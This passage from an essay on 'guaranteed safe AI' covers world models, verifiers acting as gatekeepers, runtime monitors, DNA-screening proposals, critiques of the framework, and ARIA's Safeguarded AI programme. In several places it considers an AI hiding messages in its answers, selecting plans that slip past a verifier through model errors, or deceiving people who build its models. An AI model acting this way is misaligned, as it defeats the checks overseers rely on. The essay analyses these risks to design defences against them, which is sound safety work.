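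More recent sources still describe these models as a goal. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its priorities and says they "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn models that a verifier can analyse, and cites work in which researchers can measure the model's error. But the error may change when conditions change. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that safety "cannot be inferred from predictive accuracy alone", because errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions.

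### Uncertainty about people and about the model

The world model returns a set of distributions because some uncertainties have no known probability. Suppose a delivery robot passes a doorway, and a person may or may not step out. The model includes both possibilities but assigns them no probabilities. It also specifies that the robot's brakes fail in at most one of 1,000 attempts. The risk of a collision is then zero if nobody steps out and at most 0.1% if somebody does. The verifier has to assume the worse case, so it certifies a risk of at most 0.1% per doorway.

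A model with a 2% chance of someone stepping out would give a much lower risk of 0.002%. That figure would be too low at lunchtime if more people use the door then.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend leaving probabilities out when modelling people, because they doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. The world model can instead list a set of actions each person might take, all of which the verifier has to check. Rules for safe following distances limit what other drivers are assumed to do in much the same way. In both cases, stricter assumptions allow the machine to do more but make the proof cover less behaviour. For example, assuming that people move no faster than 2 m/s lets the robot pass the doorway, but the certificate then doesn't cover a child who runs faster.

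An AI could also influence people through its answers, for example by hiding a message in a design. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. This could work for factoring a number into primes. But if 1,024 plans for a power grid satisfy the specification, the choice among them can convey ten bits. In such cases, Ammann would limit the amount of information instead, and someone would have to decide how much is safe.

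The world model may also be wrong. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a policy that provably satisfies its specification for n steps in a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε per step. The policy should then satisfy the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose ε is one in 10,000 and the system takes one step per second. The guarantee is 99% after 100 seconds, about 90% after 17 minutes and 37% after just under three hours. To keep it at 99% for a year, ε would have to be about one in three billion. The true risk may be much lower, since many errors in the model are harmless, but the proof can't show which ones are.

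Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying the system for a limited period, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This makes each proof easier, but it reduces the yearly risk from model errors only if someone uses new observations to correct the model between proofs.

The formula also needs a value for ε, which raises the same problem as unseen data. A capable AI may search many possible plans, and some may pass the verifier because the model is wrong about them. An error rate measured on ordinary plans could therefore be too low for the plans the AI selects.

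### Watching for signs that the model is wrong

The framework therefore includes a runtime monitor, which hands control to a trustworthy backup system if events contradict the world model. In their self-driving example, Dalrymple and colleagues give the backup a separate world model with weaker assumptions, so an error in the main model doesn't necessarily affect the backup.

Suppose a model predicts that the temperature inside a machine will stay below 50 degrees. A reading of 53 shows that the model is wrong, but a reading of 45 doesn't show that it is right. The monitor also can't detect a mistake about pressure without a pressure sensor. The warning must come early enough to prevent harm, which may be possible for a machine that heats up slowly, but not for a dangerous DNA sequence that has already left the laboratory.

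Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software developer who maintains a widely used testing library, likes the idea of monitoring but writes, in a comment on Ammann's response, that it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This seems too harsh, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor checks part of that condition. Still, the criticism shows that the word "guaranteed" overstates what the proof alone establishes.

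### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories can order DNA with almost any sequence, and some sequences could help someone make a dangerous virus. As one example, Dalrymple and colleagues propose an AI that screens DNA sequences. Its specification is to reject any sequence that could be used to make pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances harmful to health, and to accept useful ones. The AI must verify that the risk of harmful uses stays below a conservative limit.

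They describe the world model in one line, as the relationship between molecular structures and disease. To support the proof, it would have to contain at least:

- the proteins that a cell would make from the sequence, and their shapes
- the effects of these proteins on people of different ages and states of health
- how a virus or bacterium with this sequence would spread
- what a customer could do with the DNA, including joining it to DNA from other orders

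Nobody has such a model, and the last item requires modelling people's intentions and skills as well as biology. Ammann and Omohundro each describe a narrower task that needs a smaller world model.

| What someone must prove | What the world model must contain | What the proof leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The risk of harmful uses is below a limit (Dalrymple and colleagues) | Everything in the list above | Little, if the model is right |
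| A virus can't enter human cells (Ammann) | The proteins on human cells and how viral proteins interact with them | Toxins and other harms that don't involve a virus |
| The machine makes only sequences on an approved list (Omohundro) | The machine's hardware and software, and the ways an attacker might tamper with them | Whether the approved sequences are safe |

Ammann's version compares each protein of the virus with each protein on the surface of human cells to check whether the pair could let the virus in. If no pair can, the virus can't infect a person. The model covers only a patch of the cell's surface about 100 nanometres in radius, and it doesn't predict how ill a patient would become. The test is deliberately strict, and Ammann acknowledges that it would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

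This is a large reduction, but the model could still omit something important. For example, influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a model that included the proteins without their sugars could wrongly classify these viruses as safe. Ammann also says the wider plan for biosecurity is beyond current capabilities.

Omohundro's version needs almost no biology. A safety board decides which sequences to allow, and the machine compares each order with the board's list. The orders and the list entries are strings of letters, so the comparison can be defined exactly. A learned component may design the sequence, but the proof doesn't depend on how that component works. The board would still have to consider whether someone could join several harmless approved pieces into a harmful sequence.

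### Incomplete rules and unknown starting points

In a 2024 critique, which Ammann's response quotes at length, Andrew Dickson argues that formal proofs apply to symbols, not the physical world. Physics, chemistry and biology don't have complete sets of rules from which to derive proofs about the world. Even with those rules, engineers would need detailed measurements of the starting conditions, such as the state of a patient's body before an infection. Dickson contrasts proofs of this kind with the verification of software that helped land NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers verified that the program would run correctly, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that the computer's hardware wouldn't fail.

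Omohundro replies that the known laws of physics completely describe everyday conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues argue similarly, noting that the unsolved problem of quantum gravity, for example, appears irrelevant to today's AI systems. This answers the claim that the fundamental rules are missing, but it doesn't supply a usable model. A tyre's grip on a wet road presumably follows from known physics, yet engineers who calculate safe following distances have to measure it.

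Omohundro also replies that engineers can design systems to be easier to verify. Chip makers, for instance, follow design rules that keep the physical circuit close to its digital model. This is a good answer where engineers control the surroundings, as when they choose a chip's voltage and cooling or put a fence round a warehouse robot. It is weaker on a public street, where they can't control what pedestrians do.

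Ammann responds that a safe model must be accurate but doesn't need to be exact. It can show that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature, so it doesn't require complete data about the starting conditions. The earlier cases support this, since the vancomycin proof needs one measured concentration rather than the position of every molecule, and the aircraft proofs start from ranges of positions and speeds.

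Dickson's objection about starting conditions is therefore weak for narrow tasks in which a few measured numbers are enough to bound the danger, but much stronger in the general case. If an AI can send messages, spend money and write software, a model that allows for every possible consequence will almost always include some harmful ones, and the verifier will then approve nothing. To get useful approvals, someone has to rule out some of those consequences, and the proof depends on that decision.

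Dickson also asks how anyone can know that a proof describes a particular machine, a problem that applies to narrow tasks too. The DNA machine could have a faulty circuit or a hidden extra connection, much as a chip may round numbers differently from the network in a proof. Ammann proposes tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic checks that tie the certificate to a machine. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware underneath.

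### Whether the problem has only moved

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects more broadly to the framework: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer researchers to spend that time listing specific threats and asking why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

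Dalrymple and colleagues had already considered the objection that the world is too complex to model. One of their answers is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and other outsiders can challenge them. This is a real benefit, since people can argue about whether 8 m/s² is a high enough limit on braking, for example, but the assumptions can still be false.

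They also point out that many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can reliably make and carry out complicated plans. If an AI can do that, they argue, it is reasonable to assume that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This doesn't quite follow, because such an AI may need to predict only the results of one plan, while a safety proof must cover everything that could go wrong. The AI's internal model might also be impossible for people to read or check.

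Hatfield-Dodds also calls the weights of large models "completely intractable to reason about". Ammann largely agrees, but replies that the framework doesn't need proofs about those weights, because the gatekeeper checks what the AI proposes. The reply is sound when a proposal has a clear meaning in the world model, as a DNA sequence or a power grid plan does. It doesn't help with a network that has to recognise pedestrians, because checking the network's answer would require the missing definition of a pedestrian.

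The remaining disagreement is mostly about scope. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates point to well-understood, closed domains when they discuss feasibility, but to the dangers of general AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. Ammann accepts much of the limit on feasibility, agreeing that the framework suits electrical grids and supply chains but not chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Ammann argues that many narrow applications could still add up to substantial protection, especially for critical infrastructure. In early 2025, Hatfield-Dodds called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration.

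### The British programme changes course

By then, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had begun to fund work on the framework through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that started in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as director. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

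One strand of the programme would have paid a team to develop specialised machine learning for this work, but ARIA cancelled it shortly before applications closed. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive without the programme's help.

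Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out the new plan in May 2026 in the thesis *Safeguarded AI*. The plan moves the £18 million intended for machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. The thesis attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the lower chance of timely international agreement on gatekeepers. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

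Neither reason is a failure of world modelling, so the change isn't evidence either way about whether the original idea can work. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and air traffic control. He preferred information technology partly because results come sooner there. A firewall is also much easier to specify than a power grid, since it receives and sends data in defined formats.

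The programme still plans to work on physical systems, including energy, transport and medical devices, before it ends in 2027. For scientific models where the causes are uncertain, such as models of epidemics or the economy, Ammann suggests that verification may have to check consistency instead of correctness. A proof could then show that a model's parts don't contradict each other, but not that an epidemic will follow the model.

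### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Formal verification of ordinary software has meanwhile become much easier. Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) how the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026). Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

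The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests programs for crashes by running them on large numbers of generated inputs. Each library has one or more entry points, small test programs that pass an input to the library's code. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these and show that each program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, for every input under 64 MB.

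Suppose a program reads a number n from the first byte of a file and then copies n bytes into a space that holds 100. One byte can represent any number up to 255, so a file that starts with 200 makes the program write outside its space. A test finds the error only if it tries a number above 100. If the programmer adds a line that rejects such numbers, a proof can show that no file will cause this error.

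The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, compared with four million for the number of possible pictures the braking network could receive. This doesn't prevent a proof because "does not crash", unlike "gives the correct label", has a clear meaning for every input, including random static.

The property is also modest, since a program that opened every picture file as a blank image could satisfy it. The proofs cover only the chosen entry points and assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. That model is an environment model too, but engineers designed the processor and the operating system, and can compare the model with the documentation and behaviour of both.

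### What cheaper proofs change

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, specifications, models and assumptions become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing the work that remains. But Ammann reaches the same conclusion in the 2026 thesis, and Keles (2026), though optimistic about the technology, also warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

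Faster proofs help only indirectly with modelling the environment. An AI could quickly prove safe following distances for a hundred combinations of slope, tyres and weather, but the car would still have to recognise which one applies, and someone would have to measure the grip on ice. AI can also suggest features missing from a model, or derive surprising consequences of the model for people to review. In a response to critics, Ammann recommends this kind of help but warns against fully automating the modelling, because people might then miss the AI's mistakes or deliberate deception.

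When proofs are easy to produce, engineers can more easily change the boundary of the learned component. They can verify more of the software around a network, or replace part of the network with ordinary code that has a proof. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* illustrates the limit of this method with the example of a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket, but not one to recognise their mother. Steering and planning may therefore move into verified code, while perception remains in the network.

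Proofs that are easier to produce help with unseen inputs when the property is defined for every input, as it is for the software libraries, but they don't provide a description of all future street scenes. They are more useful for later versions of a system, since an AI can write a new proof each time a developer changes the code. It could do the same for a retrained dosing network, whose specification is a single inequality, but a retrained pedestrian detector would first need a formal specification.
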